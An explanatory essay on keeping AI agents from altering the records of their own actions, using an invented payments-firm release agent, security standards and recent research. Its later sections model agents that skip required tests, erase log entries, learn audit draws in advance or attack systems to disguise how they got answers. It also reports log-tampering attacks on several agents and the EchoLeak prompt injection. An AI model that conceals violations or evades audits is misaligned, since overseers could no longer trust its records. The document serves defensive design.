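# Separating authority over an AI system's records from authority over its deployments

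## What counts as an AI system's record, and who can change it?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or calling a cloud service, rather than only producing text. Its records are the information that the software around it stores as it works about which system it was, what permissions it had and what it did. Whoever runs the agent can grant two kinds of authority. Authority over deployments is the power to start, stop, change or act through a live system. Authority over records is the power to edit, move, archive or delete the records, to change how long the organisation keeps them, or to switch recording off. A long-standing rule of security practice, applied to agents, is that different parties should hold these two kinds of authority. Someone who can both release software and rewrite the log of the release can falsify that log, and even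 an honest operator with both powers cannot prove that she left it alone.

The following example, used throughout, is invented. A payments firm runs a release agent. When engineers finish a software change, the agent tests it, ships it to the live service that moves customers' money, adjusts settings, and rolls the change back if errors increase. The firm keeps the agent's transcripts and action logs for 400 days in cloud storage. One Friday, a release charges some customers twice, and the firm wants to know why.

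### The kinds of record

| Record | What it holds | What the payments firm can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | One automatic entry per tool call, with time, inputs and result | Which command changed the charging code, and when |
| Full transcript | Everything that went into and came out of the large language model (LLM) at the agent's core: instructions, files, written reasoning, replies | What the agent had in front of it when it went ahead |
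| History of settings and permissions | Each configuration, with its dates and the person who changed it | Whether the agent had the right to skip a test that day, and who gave it that right |
| Approvals | Who agreed to which action, and when | Whether a person agreed to this release or to an earlier draft of it |
| Model and system version | The exact model and the version of the software around it | Whether other agents share the fault, and how to rerun the events |
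| Test results | What the firm tested before release, on which version | What the firm knew beforehand |
| Incident report | An account that people write afterwards from the other records | What investigators concluded, and whether it has happened before |

One kind of record cannot replace another. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches records to the possible causes of an incident. Some causes lie in the system, such as its training data or the code that connects the model to its tools. Others lie in its surroundings, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. The rest are errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. A log of changes to the system is relevant only to causes in the system, and details of a tool are relevant only to causes in the surroundings. The model's written reasoning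 is relevant to all three kinds of cause, although it does not always match the process that produced the action.

Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft repaired the flaw after researchers reported it. Outsiders can tell from public information that Copilot's safeguards let the instructions through, but not whether the model failed to recognise them as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues write that an investigator would need the activity logs, the reasoning traces and the history of changes to Copilot's defences to find out.

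A provider can change which model version a name refers to, so the research tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) logs both the identifier it requested and the one the provider reported.

Settings need the same care, because they show only what an agent could do, and a record of the run is needed to show what it did. Zhao (2026) illustrates the difference with a teaching case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's own log contains a confirmation click from the chat window, but the authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no record of an approval covering it. If the server's log is complete, it is enough to show that the email was not approved. Zhao concludes more generally that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it, and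 notes that agents often record their own approvals.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly keep the inputs, outputs, timings and context of each run, but far fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed an action. Timings and outputs are readily available, whereas someone has to deliberately attach the permission to the action. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an "envelope" that does this at the start of each of an agent's investigations. It records the agent's version, the version of its permission policy and the chain of people or agents on whose authority the agent acts.

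Business data and an agent's memory files are easy to confuse with records. The payments firm's ledger of customer payments is business data, which the agent's software works on and finance staff correct every day. The log entry showing that the agent ran a command against the ledger is a record. A transcript is a record that can also contain business data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves whatever passes through a tool to a transcript on disk, including file contents and any password a command prints, according to Anthropic's *claude directory* documentation. A transcript at the payments firm will likewise contain some customer data. An agent's memory files are working data because the agent has to be free to rewrite its notes to itself. The record is the history of what those notes contained at each step.

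A backup is a copy for restoring a system after a failure. It may well contain old logs, but it follows its own schedule, and the next cycle can overwrite them without anyone checking whether an investigation still needs them. A firm therefore can't rely on backups to recover deleted logs.

### What people and agents can do to records and deployments

Authority over deployments may let a party start a system, stop it, change it, roll it back to an earlier version, grant access to it, and call tools through it. The release agent needs most of these powers to do its job.

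The operations on records are:

- appending a new entry;
- reading entries;
- editing an existing entry;
- archiving, which moves entries to cheaper or slower storage;
- deleting entries;
- changing the retention policy, the rule that sets how long each kind of record stays and what happens to it afterwards;
- switching recording off;
- controlling the encryption keys without which nobody can read the entries.

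The release agent has to append entries to the log, and it may have to read recent ones to see what it did. It needs no other access. Read access also deserves some caution, because a complete log can hold the whole task, the intermediate reasoning and personal data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that this makes the log a high-value target.

None of these operations has "delete" in its name, but several can destroy a record. For example, suppose the payments firm changes how long it retains logs in S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). A new expiry rule in S3 applies to existing objects as well as later ones. AWS's *Managing the lifecycle of objects* gives the example of a 30-day rule, which queues everything older than 30 days for removal. If the store held 400 days of logs, adding that rule would queue about 370 days of them for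 removal without anyone issuing a delete command.

CloudWatch, AWS's logging service, works similarly. One call sets the retention period, and according to AWS's *PutRetentionPolicy* page, the service typically deletes expired entries within 72 hours. The customer cannot recover them. AWS's *How do I restore or prevent deletion of logs or log groups* recommends preventing such losses by denying three permissions: two that delete logs outright and the one that changes retention.

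Archiving can amount to deletion, although it is a milder operation and usually harmless. An archive may have a shorter retention period than the original store, or be out of reach of the tools investigators search with. Records can also be lost in the move. In Zhao's teaching case, a storage migration destroys an hour of the authorisation server's log, so the auditor cannot reach a verdict on an email sent in that hour. Another reason to treat the powers to archive and delete together is that one configuration often contains both. A sample AWS rule moves logs to cheaper storage after 30 days and to archive storage after 90, then deletes them a year after creation. Anyone with permission to change when the logs are moved can also change when they are deleted.

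Whoever controls the encryption keys can destroy records without touching the files. AWS warns that deleting a key is irreversible and leaves all data encrypted under it unrecoverable, with narrow exceptions. If the key is a public-private pair, users can keep encrypting new data with the public half after someone has deleted the private half, and no error message appears. A log that used such a key would seem to grow normally, but nobody could read the new entries.

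Switching recording off differs from all of these because the records are never created, so they cannot be recovered. Zhao distinguishes the integrity of a log (nobody has altered its entries) from its completeness (every event has an entry). Signatures and similar devices protect integrity, but no field in a log can reveal an event that was never recorded. To find such an event, an auditor has to compare the log with another record that the agent does not write.

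Authority over a deployment can also give someone authority over its records. If the logging code is part of the deployment, anyone who can change the deployment can change what it logs. Most of the logging approaches that Wang and colleagues compare are built into the agent's own runtime or framework, while a smaller group observes the agent from outside, at a network gateway or in the operating system. According to Anthropic, the person who starts Claude Code can set an environment variable so that it writes no transcript. A firm could therefore remove all of its release team's deletion rights, and the team could still run the agent without a record.

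### Separation of duties, least privilege and dual authorisation

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no party can complete it alone. At the payments firm, the engineer who writes a change cannot also approve its release. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes separation of duties in its catalogue of security controls, with another entry for protecting audit information against unauthorised modification and deletion.

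Least privilege means giving each party only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The release agent has to write log entries, so it gets permission to append them but not to delete them. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, takes the principle from a list by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder. The same list includes the idea that a system unable to prevent a break-in should at least record it reliably.

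Dual authorisation is a control that requires two authorised people to approve the same step before an action runs. Separation of duties can also assign people to different steps, for instance when one team ships software and only another team can delete the logs.

### Who holds both powers by default

The same person or system can end up with both powers without anyone in the organisation having chosen this. On a cloud platform, an account with full administrator rights can deploy software, rewrite the retention rules and delete the logs, and it keeps those rights until someone removes them. The customer has to set up the denials that AWS recommends. At the payments firm, the engineer who set up the release agent also used such an account to create the log store, and gave the agent credentials with the same rights, because that was the quickest way to get the setup working.

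In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied several agents that run on a user's own machine, including OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that works with the user's files, email and accounts. They report that most such agents write a simple log file in JSON, a plain-text data format, and that malicious tools or add-on skills can overwrite it. Conventional operating systems offer protections against this, such as marking a file so that programs can add lines but not alter old ones. The agents mostly lack an equivalent.

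Pirch and colleagues then tested the weakness on four agents, mostly at the recommended default settings, allowing up to three attempts per attack. In the log test, the attacker could only send the agent messages and had no access to the machine. Log tampering succeeded on OpenClaw and on NemoClaw, Nvidia's protective wrapper around it. It also succeeded on IronClaw, whose developers made security the priority. It failed on Nanobot, a minimal agent that the researchers ran with its optional sandbox switched on. Four agents are a small sample, and the researchers left out coding assistants, arguing that their environments are more tightly controlled. Still, tampering worked even on products that their makers promote as safe. NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that the agent systems themselves cannot tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*.

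Claude Code, one of those coding assistants, stores its transcripts as unencrypted text files in the user's home directory. Anthropic states that "OS file permissions are the only protection." A program running under a user's account ordinarily has that user's file permissions, so an agent could open and change the transcript of its own session unless a sandbox or a permission rule prevents it. The software deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. The user can shorten that to a single day, or run a purge command that removes a project's transcripts at once. An organisation can take over the choice of retention period through central settings that override the user's.

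Model providers may hold a second copy of the transcripts. Anthropic's *Data usage* page lists 30 days as the standard retention period for commercial customers of Claude Code, though some can choose zero retention. If the payments firm's provider had similar terms, its copy of a release transcript would be gone after about a month. For the rest of the 400 days, the only copy would be in the firm's own cloud store, which the administrator account can empty.

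Some firms have even less of a record. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak, who leads incident response work at the security company LevelBlue, describes investigations into staff use of unapproved AI tools. She says her team has many times asked a client for logs and been told three days later that the client couldn't find them or had never stored them.

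## Where does the rule come from, and what does it require?

The rule is older than computers. Bookkeepers have long divided a transaction among three people: one authorises it, another holds the money or goods, and a third records it. If a storekeeper steals a crate, the shelves no longer match the ledger, and someone will notice at the next stock count. If she also keeps the ledger, she can write the crate off as damaged, and the count will match the ledger. When someone else keeps it, she can still steal the crate, but she needs an accomplice to hide the theft.

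At the payments firm, the engineer who approves a release has the authorising role. The release agent has custody of the live service, as the storekeeper has custody of the goods, and the action log serves as the ledger.

### The collapse of Barings

Losses at a Singapore subsidiary ruined Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, in February 1995. The Board of Banking Supervision published the findings of the official inquiry that July in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, summarised them to Parliament the same day, and his statement is in Hansard (1995), the official record of debates.

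Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of the subsidiary in 1992. He had permission to trade futures contracts on the Singapore and Osaka exchanges at once to profit from small price differences between them. Each purchase was supposed to have a matching sale, so his managers thought the business carried little risk. Leeson instead made large unmatched bets on Japanese share and bond prices. He also ran the back office, which processes the paperwork for trades, so he could have his deals settled and recorded on his own instructions, as *The Role of the Regulators in the Collapse of Barings* explains. He put the losses in secret accounts and reported profits to London.

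Leeson's hidden loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. By 27 February 1995 it was £827 million, or £927 million including the cost of closing out his positions, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million. The group had about £350 million of capital at the end of that year, so it might have survived if someone had found the loss then. Because Leeson controlled the books, he could hide the loss for another two months, during which it grew fourfold.

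In 1994 Barings' internal auditors recommended taking the back office away from Leeson, but management did not do so. The subsidiary's outside auditor judged its controls satisfactory that year.

The double role was one of several failures. The London office sent money to Singapore without checking the requests against trades. Managers in London apparently believed they were lending clients more than £300 million, against collateral of about £31 million, and didn't ask why. London also received some information about the account Leeson used to hide his losses, but nobody there analysed it. An independent back office would have produced accurate records, but someone would still have had to read them. Clarke said only that the double role made the deception easier. The inquiry nevertheless included segregation of duties in its five lessons for management and called it fundamental to an effective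 control system.

### How the rule entered computing

Twenty years before Barings failed, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for controlling access to stored information in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One was least privilege, which they proposed mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it is useful even where nobody has bad intentions. It also helps investigators, who have fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege.

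Another principle was separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because its owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the point to Roger Needham and gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons as examples. Dual authorisation is based on this principle. Barings needed a simpler arrangement, in which one person traded and another settled the trades.

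The paper also shows why it can be hard to tell who has authority over a file. Someone checking whether a user called O'Hara could get at file X has to look beyond O'Hara's own access, because O'Hara might be able to change the list of people with access, or change who may change that list. An engineer at the payments firm might have no right to delete logs but be able to edit the firm's permission rules. She could grant herself the right, delete the logs and then revoke the right.

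Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that records could be relied on to reveal a break-in. A thief who forces open a flimsy filing cabinet with a strong padlock leaves visible damage, but a clever attacker in a computer system can undo the damage and erase any record of tampering stored inside the system. This is a good reason to keep the record somewhere the attacker has no access.

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accountancy firm Ernst & Whinney, drew on bookkeeping in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military security dealt mainly with who could read secrets, but they argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error, and so about who can change data. In their model, users can change important data only through approved programs, called transformation procedures. A clerk can run a procedure that debits one account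 and credits another by the same amount, but cannot type a new balance into either. Someone must first certify that the procedure leaves the data in a valid state. The system then enforces a list of which users may run which procedures on which data.

Clark and Wilson wrote nine rules for such a system, and two are especially relevant to an agent's records:

- **The log rule.** Every transformation procedure must write to an append-only log, with enough information for someone to reconstruct the operation later. Clark and Wilson compared this with the practice of bookkeepers before computers, who wrote in ink and corrected a mistake with a new entry. Any erasure in the books was then a sign of fraud.
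- **The certifier rule.** Only the person who certifies a procedure may change the list of who can run it and on what data, and that person may not run it. Otherwise one employee could write a procedure that pays her, approve it and use it.

The log rule depends on the certifier rule, because anyone who can change a procedure can also change what it logs. Under Clark and Wilson's rules, the engineer who runs the payments firm's release agent could not also approve a new version without logging.

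In October 1987 the US government's standards body, the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988), co-sponsored a workshop in response to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

### Static and dynamic separation

Large organisations usually apply these ideas through role-based access control, which assigns permissions to roles and roles to people. Two NIST researchers, David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn, described it in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992), which cites Clark and Wilson. The later US standard, ANSI INCITS 359, defines two kinds of separation.

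Static separation limits the roles that a user can hold at all. The administrator chooses a set of conflicting roles, R, and a number n of at least 2. No user may then hold n or more roles from R:

|roles(u) ∩ R| < n, for every user u

Here roles(u) is the set of roles that user u holds, and the vertical bars give the number of those roles that are also in R. Suppose R at the payments firm contains release operator, log custodian and deletion approver. With n = 3, a person could hold any two of these roles, including release operator and log custodian, the combination the firm wants to prevent. The firm should therefore choose n = 2, which limits each person to one of them.

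Dynamic separation lets a user hold conflicting roles but not use them in the same session, the period between logging in and logging out. The formula is the same, except that it counts the roles active in one session. This suits tasks where the danger is in doing two things at once. It is too weak for records, which concern things already done, because an engineer could ship a release in one session and delete its log in the next.

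A stricter kind of dynamic separation depends on the history of each item. For example, a clerk may prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but may never issue a cheque for a voucher he prepared. Clark and Wilson regarded dynamic separation as a very difficult requirement. Nash and Poland disagreed in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), giving an example from commercial practice that a system could enforce efficiently. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. It followed a sensible policy that included separation of duty but failed Clark and Wilson's rules, so a system can evidently separate duties without following the 1987 model exactly.

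The history-based version would help a firm with too few staff for a full-time custodian. Engineers could take turns looking after the logs, as long as none of them handled the logs of their own releases. But the system would have to record who made each release, and that history would also need protection from the engineers.

### What the NIST catalogue requires

The most detailed official statement of the rule is in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), also known as SP 800-53, Revision 5. It is a catalogue of security measures, or controls, for US federal systems other than national security systems, though private organisations may also use it. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, assigns controls to three baselines, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. A control outside all three is optional unless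 the organisation adopts it or is bound by another rule that requires it. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which strengthens a basic control.

| Control | What the organisation has to do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify and document the duties that need separating, and define access rights to support this | Moderate and high |
| AC-6, least privilege | Allow users, and processes acting for them, only the access that their assigned tasks need | Moderate and high |
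| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and alert someone when it detects any of these | All three |
| AU-9(1), write-once media | Write logs to media whose hardware prevents rewriting | Optional |
| AU-9(2), separate storage | Store logs on a physically different system or component from the one they describe | High |
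| AU-9(3), cryptographic protection | Use cryptography to protect the integrity of logs and logging tools | High |
| AU-9(4), restricted access | Let only a chosen subset of privileged users manage logging | Moderate and high |
| AU-9(5), dual authorisation | Require two people to approve moving or deleting chosen logs | Optional |
| AU-9(6), read-only access | Give chosen privileged users permission to read logs but not change them | Optional |
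| AU-9(7), different operating system | Store logs on a component with a different operating system from the one they describe | Optional |
| CP-9(7), deletion of backups | Require two people to approve deleting or destroying chosen backups | Optional |

Under AC-5, the organisation chooses which duties to separate. In the accompanying discussion, NIST gives the related example that staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. This example is guidance, so an organisation could satisfy the control by separating different duties.

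The basic AU-9 control covers log settings as well as log entries, because NIST's definition of audit information, which appears in STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, includes both. Turning off logging without permission would therefore violate the control even on a low-impact system. But AU-9 prohibits only unauthorised changes, and an administrator whose account has the right to delete logs is authorised to delete them.

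AU-9(4) deals with that administrator. According to its explanation, reproduced in *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information*, privileged users who are themselves subject to an audit may make it unreliable by obstructing the logging or altering the records, so organisations should separate audit privileges from other privileges. FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for government use, applies this enhancement at its moderate and high levels, according to Cloudaware's *AU-9(5) Protection of Audit Information*. The enhancement restricts audit privileges to a subset of privileged users but doesn't specify who may be in it, so a careless organisation could include its release engineers.

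Dual authorisation under AU-9(5) is optional, and the organisation decides whether it covers moving logs, deleting them or both. The options do not include editing an entry or switching off recording. In guidance given in myctrl.tools' *AU-9(5) Dual Authorization*, NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion between two approvers less likely. NIST makes an exception where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response.

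A US Defense Department requirement for operating systems, reproduced by ATO Pathways, makes dual authorisation compulsory for any manual move or deletion of audit information. Authorised automatic processes are exempt, which is practical because nobody could approve every scheduled deletion by hand, but someone could get around the rule by changing the schedule. If one administrator at the payments firm could shorten the retention period alone, the automatic process would delete the logs early without a second approval.

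The enhancements on storage address intruders as well as insiders. If logs are kept on a separate machine, someone who takes over the original machine doesn't automatically control its logs. Running a different operating system on the log machine, which Open Security Architecture lists as AU-9(7), makes it less likely that one software flaw will expose both machines. CP-9(7) extends two-person approval to backups, which may hold the last surviving copy of a deleted log. It applies only to the backups that the organisation names, so the firm would have to include its log backups.

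The baselines require only part of the full list. Separate storage is required only at the high level, and no baseline requires a second approver. An agency could therefore meet the moderate baseline while keeping its logs on the same machine as the software they describe and letting one administrator delete them alone.

### What carries over to AI agents

Much of this applies to agents unchanged. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege covers programs as well as people, and AC-6 covers processes that act on a user's behalf. An agent can delete a log by mistake, and removing its permission to delete logs prevents this whether or not the agent has anything like a motive. Clark and Wilson's append-only log works the same way whether a clerk or an agent starts the procedure.

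The older rules treat each account as one person, but one agent can run under many accounts at once. Suppose the payments firm gives its release agent one account for shipping software and another for tidying the log store, and assigns a conflicting role to each. The static constraint counts the accounts as two users with one role each, so it detects no violation, even though the same agent has both powers. Limits on simultaneous sessions don't solve this. NIST states that its control on them, AC-10, does not address a single user with sessions on several accounts. The firm would have to apply the constraint to whoever controls the accounts, and treat all of an agent's accounts as one user. It is harder to decide whether two separate agents can count as independent parties when one approves the other's actions.

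Agents also act through people's credentials. Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity that receives permissions a principal, and made it the unit of accountability in a computer system. When an engineer lets an agent work under her account, she and the agent become one principal. The agent gains all her permissions, including any its task doesn't need, and the log shows her name beside actions she may never have seen. One agent can also act as two principals, if the engineer and the log custodian use the same assistant. The firm has correctly separated the two people, but an assistant with access to both sets of credentials can ship a release and delete the record of it.

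Separation of duties among people also works partly because they fear punishment. A clerk who wants to falsify the books needs a colleague's help, and if the colleague reports her, she could lose her job or go to prison. An agent has no job to lose, so a firm cannot count on the threat of dismissal to deter it. Fear of punishment did not stop Leeson either, and his access to the books let him keep hiding his losses. The payments firm can withhold that access from its release agent.

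## Why should an agent be unable to change the record of its own actions?

The argument for withholding that access has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reviewers look at most of what an agent does only after it has acted, if they look at all.
2. They therefore rely on the record.
3. A record is evidence about a party's conduct only if that party cannot choose its contents after acting.
4. So if an agent can both act and change the record, reviewers learn little or nothing from a clean one.

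People review an agent's actions afterward mainly because there are too many to check beforehand. The payments firm's release agent may make several hundred tool calls in a day, and checking each one first could take an engineer as long as doing the releases herself. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists auditing after the fact as one of three key practices for overseeing agents, along with real-time monitoring and steering.

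Even reading the records afterwards is expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a group of agents that had broken into another company's systems. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens (words or fragments of words). METR used AI models for much of the reading and spent about $400,000 on them, or roughly $300 per transcript. A firm won't spend that on a routine release, so its reviewers will read only a sample. Neither source reports how many agent actions are reviewed beforehand, afterwards or never, so the first premise is plausible but unmeasured. It is also false for any action that a person approves in advance.

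Reviewers have some evidence besides the record. Customers who were charged twice will complain whatever the log contains, and the firm can rerun its tests on the released code. But a complaint doesn't show which command caused the charge or whether the agent had permission to run it.

The third premise includes the words "after acting" because an agent always influences its record by choosing what to do. If the log is accurate and the agent can't edit it, the agent has to behave well to get a clean log. Being able to edit the log later would let the agent have a clean one however it behaved.

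Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem of altered records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers a case where a real audit team and a second agent check the first agent's work, but an operator has access to the machine that holds the logs. If the operator later alters a log, neither reviewer can detect it. The paper therefore grades this arrangement no higher than one in which the agent reviews itself. That conclusion comes from reasoning, not an experiment, but it is hard to fault because all the reviewers read the same altered log.

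An agent that cannot edit old entries could still write false new ones, and storage that prevents changes would then preserve them. Software outside the agent should therefore write the most important entries.

### What a clean log is worth

Suppose the release agent breaks a rule in 2% of releases, for example by skipping a required test. Anyone who reads the logs can see 95% of these violations, and the log of a release without a violation always looks clean. Out of 10,000 releases, 200 contain a violation. The logs reveal 190 of them, leaving 10 among the 9,810 releases with clean logs. A release with a clean log therefore has about a 0.1% chance of containing a violation.

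Now suppose the agent erases 80% of the entries that would expose it. The log then shows only 38 violations, and the other 162 are among the 9,962 releases with clean logs. The chance that a release with a clean log involved a violation is now about 1.6%.

In general, let v be the share of releases with a violation, d the share of violations that an untouched log exposes, and e the share of exposing entries that the agent erases. Then

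P(violation, given a clean log) = v(1 − d(1 − e)) / [v(1 − d(1 − e)) + (1 − v)]

| Share of exposing entries erased | Violations exposed, out of 200 | Violations behind a clean log | Chance of a violation, given a clean log |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 171 | 29 | 0.3% |
| 80% | 38 | 162 | 1.6% |
| All | 0 | 200 | 2% |

Before reading the log, the reviewer puts the chance of a violation at 2%. If nobody could have edited the log, finding it clean lowers that chance to 0.1%. If the agent erases 80% of the entries that would expose a violation, a clean log lowers it only to 1.6%, which is hardly worth the effort of reading. If the agent erases all of them, a clean log doesn't change the reviewer's estimate.

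The 10% row shows that a log can still be useful even if the agent can edit it. The log loses value in proportion to how much the agent erases, or how much the reviewer suspects it erases. But she can't learn that amount from the log itself, because the erased entries are gone. If she assumes that the agent erased nothing when it erased 80%, she will report a risk 16 times too low.

### When the threat of an audit deters an agent

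The calculation above treats the rate of violations as fixed, but an agent might break fewer rules if it expects an audit. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) examine when that expectation is enough to deter violations.

In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to put into concealment. The provider that trains the agent writes the agent's training objective, sets the size of the sanction, and commits in advance to a random draw that decides how it will evaluate the agent's work. The agent knows the odds and chooses the option with the best expected outcome for itself.

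The model builds on a result from the economics of crime that Gans and Holden credit to Gary Becker (1968). Punishment deters if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so a large enough penalty lets the authorities inspect rarely. This has limits with people, because a fine can't take more than a person owns, and people want compensation for taking a job with severe risks. A provider, however, can make the penalty in an agent's training objective as large as it likes.

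Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent, including those with the most to gain, under three conditions:

- The evidence of a violation survives the agent's attempts to conceal it.
- The agent cannot learn the result of the audit draw before it acts.
- The provider can scale up the sanction, and is not limited to withholding the reward for the task.

The following inequality is a simplification of their model. An audit deters an agent if

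p × s × F > g

where p is the probability of an audit, s is the probability that the evidence survives until the audit, F is the sanction and g is the gain from the violation. If the gain is 1, the firm audits 5% of releases and the evidence always survives, then the sanction has to exceed 20. If the evidence survives only a fifth of the time, the sanction has to exceed 100. If the evidence never survives, the left side is zero and no sanction is large enough. The inequality also shows why withholding the reward is too weak a penalty. If F can be no larger than g, the left side cannot exceed the right even when every audit succeeds.

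The simplification leaves out that s depends on the agent's choices. An agent tries harder to hide violations when it has more to fear from an audit, so in the model, stronger auditing leaves the remaining violations better hidden.

In this invented example, an agent that skips a test faces a sanction of 10 if the evidence survives. The evidence always survives if the agent leaves it alone, but the agent can give up 1 unit to conceal it, which reduces the chance of survival to 20%. One agent gains 1.5 from skipping the test and another gains 3. The table shows each agent's expected gain after subtracting the expected sanction and any units used for concealment. An agent that complies gains zero.

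| Audit probability | Gain of 1.5, open violation | Gain of 1.5, concealed | Gain of 3, open violation | Gain of 3, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 40% | −2.5 | −0.3 | −1 | 1.2 |

When the firm audits 10% of releases, both agents do best by breaking the rule openly. When it audits 40%, the agent with the smaller gain complies, but the agent with the larger gain starts to conceal its violations. The firm now catches that agent 8% of the time (40% × 20%), down from 10%, despite auditing four times as often. If the firm judged its audits by how many violations they found, it would think the problem had nearly gone away.

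If the agents can't change the log, they can't conceal a skipped test, and the 40% audit rate deters both of them. If they could instead give up 1 unit to erase all the evidence, the second agent would have a net gain of 2 from skipping the test, whatever the audit rate or sanction. Gans and Holden prove more generally that if an agent gives up less to erase the evidence than it gains from the violation, neither more audits nor larger sanctions will deter every type of agent.

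The provider can then try to increase what the agent loses by concealing evidence, or remove some of the ways to conceal it. In the example, an agent that gains 3 would stop if it lost more than 3 by erasing the evidence. The provider can also reduce how much more the agent gains by breaking the rule than by taking its best alternative. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for stopping. If a task has no authorised solution and stopping earns nothing, an unauthorised attempt that carries no loss can never leave the agent worse off than stopping. At the payments firm, an agent that scores points only for completed releases has a reason to skip a test it cannot pass. It would have less reason to do so if it also scored points for reporting the failure.

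It is hard to keep the draw, the random choice of which actions to audit, secret. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, study systems that audit a random share of an agent's actions to estimate how often it breaks the rules. In a simulation of 500 episodes with a 20% audit rate, they gave a constructed adversary advance knowledge of each draw. It attempted violations in 79.2% of episodes, but the estimate from the audits was zero. They also prove that once the draw leaks, raising the audit rate cannot restore a valid estimate. In Gans and Holden's model, if an agent can pay to learn the draw, there is a minimum audit rate that heavier sanctions cannot lower.

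Zhu and colleagues recommend auditing after the action is complete where possible, because the agent then learns of the audit too late to change what it did. The payments firm could choose each Monday which of the previous week's releases to examine. The logs would have to stay intact until then, so it would matter even more that the agent cannot edit them.

Gans and Holden's results are theorems about an idealised agent, published in a working paper without peer review. They warn that a penalty written into a training objective need not change how a real agent ranks its options. The paper was prompted by the intrusion of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that case, they conclude, the evidence of the main violation survived, and deterrence failed on the other two conditions. Protecting the record is necessary in their model but not sufficient. It may still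 be the easiest condition for a firm that rents its model to meet. The payments firm doesn't write the model's training objective and cannot scale the sanctions in it, but it can decide who may delete its logs.

### Why a credible check can encourage tampering

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models agents that have already obtained an answer by forbidden means. They must decide whether to attack other systems in the hope of making the record of how they got the answer look legitimate. A mean field game models many similar agents, each responding to the behaviour of the whole group.

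For an agent acting alone, Graber's condition for an attack to be worthwhile is

π × ψ > (1 − π) × η

Here π (pi) is the agent's estimate of the probability that someone will check how it got the answer. The reachability of the record, ψ (psi), is the rate at which an attacker can expect to succeed in altering it. The hazard, η (eta), is the rate at which the attacker expects to be shut down. The hazard is weighted by 1 − π because the agent loses something by being shut down only if nobody was going to check. If someone was, the agent would have scored nothing anyway. The full model adds a term for what the agents can achieve together.

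Rearranging the condition gives the belief above which the agent attacks:

π* = η / (ψ + η)

If reachability is twice the hazard, an agent attacks once it thinks a check is more than one-third likely. If reachability is a ninth of the hazard, it attacks only if it thinks a check is more than 90% likely. If the agent cannot reach the record at all, no probability below 100% is enough to make it attack.

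Agents therefore have more reason to tamper with the record when they think a check is more likely. In one of Graber's simulations, on an invented population, no agents attacked when they thought a check was 20% likely, about two-thirds attacked at 28%, and all attacked by 40%. An evaluator could prevent the attack by announcing that nobody will check, but then the evaluation could not detect cheating. Graber prefers to put the record out of the agents' reach, which works whatever they believe. Another option is to make an attack riskier, for instance by planting decoy credentials that alert the defenders when used.

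This is compatible with Gans and Holden's finding that more auditing deters some violations, because their agent has yet to decide whether to break the rule, while Graber's agents have already broken it and can only decide whether to cover it up. Both findings could apply to the payments firm. A warning that auditors read the logs might stop the release agent from skipping a test, but if the agent has already skipped one, the warning gives it a reason to alter the log. The firm should therefore secure the log before it announces the audits.

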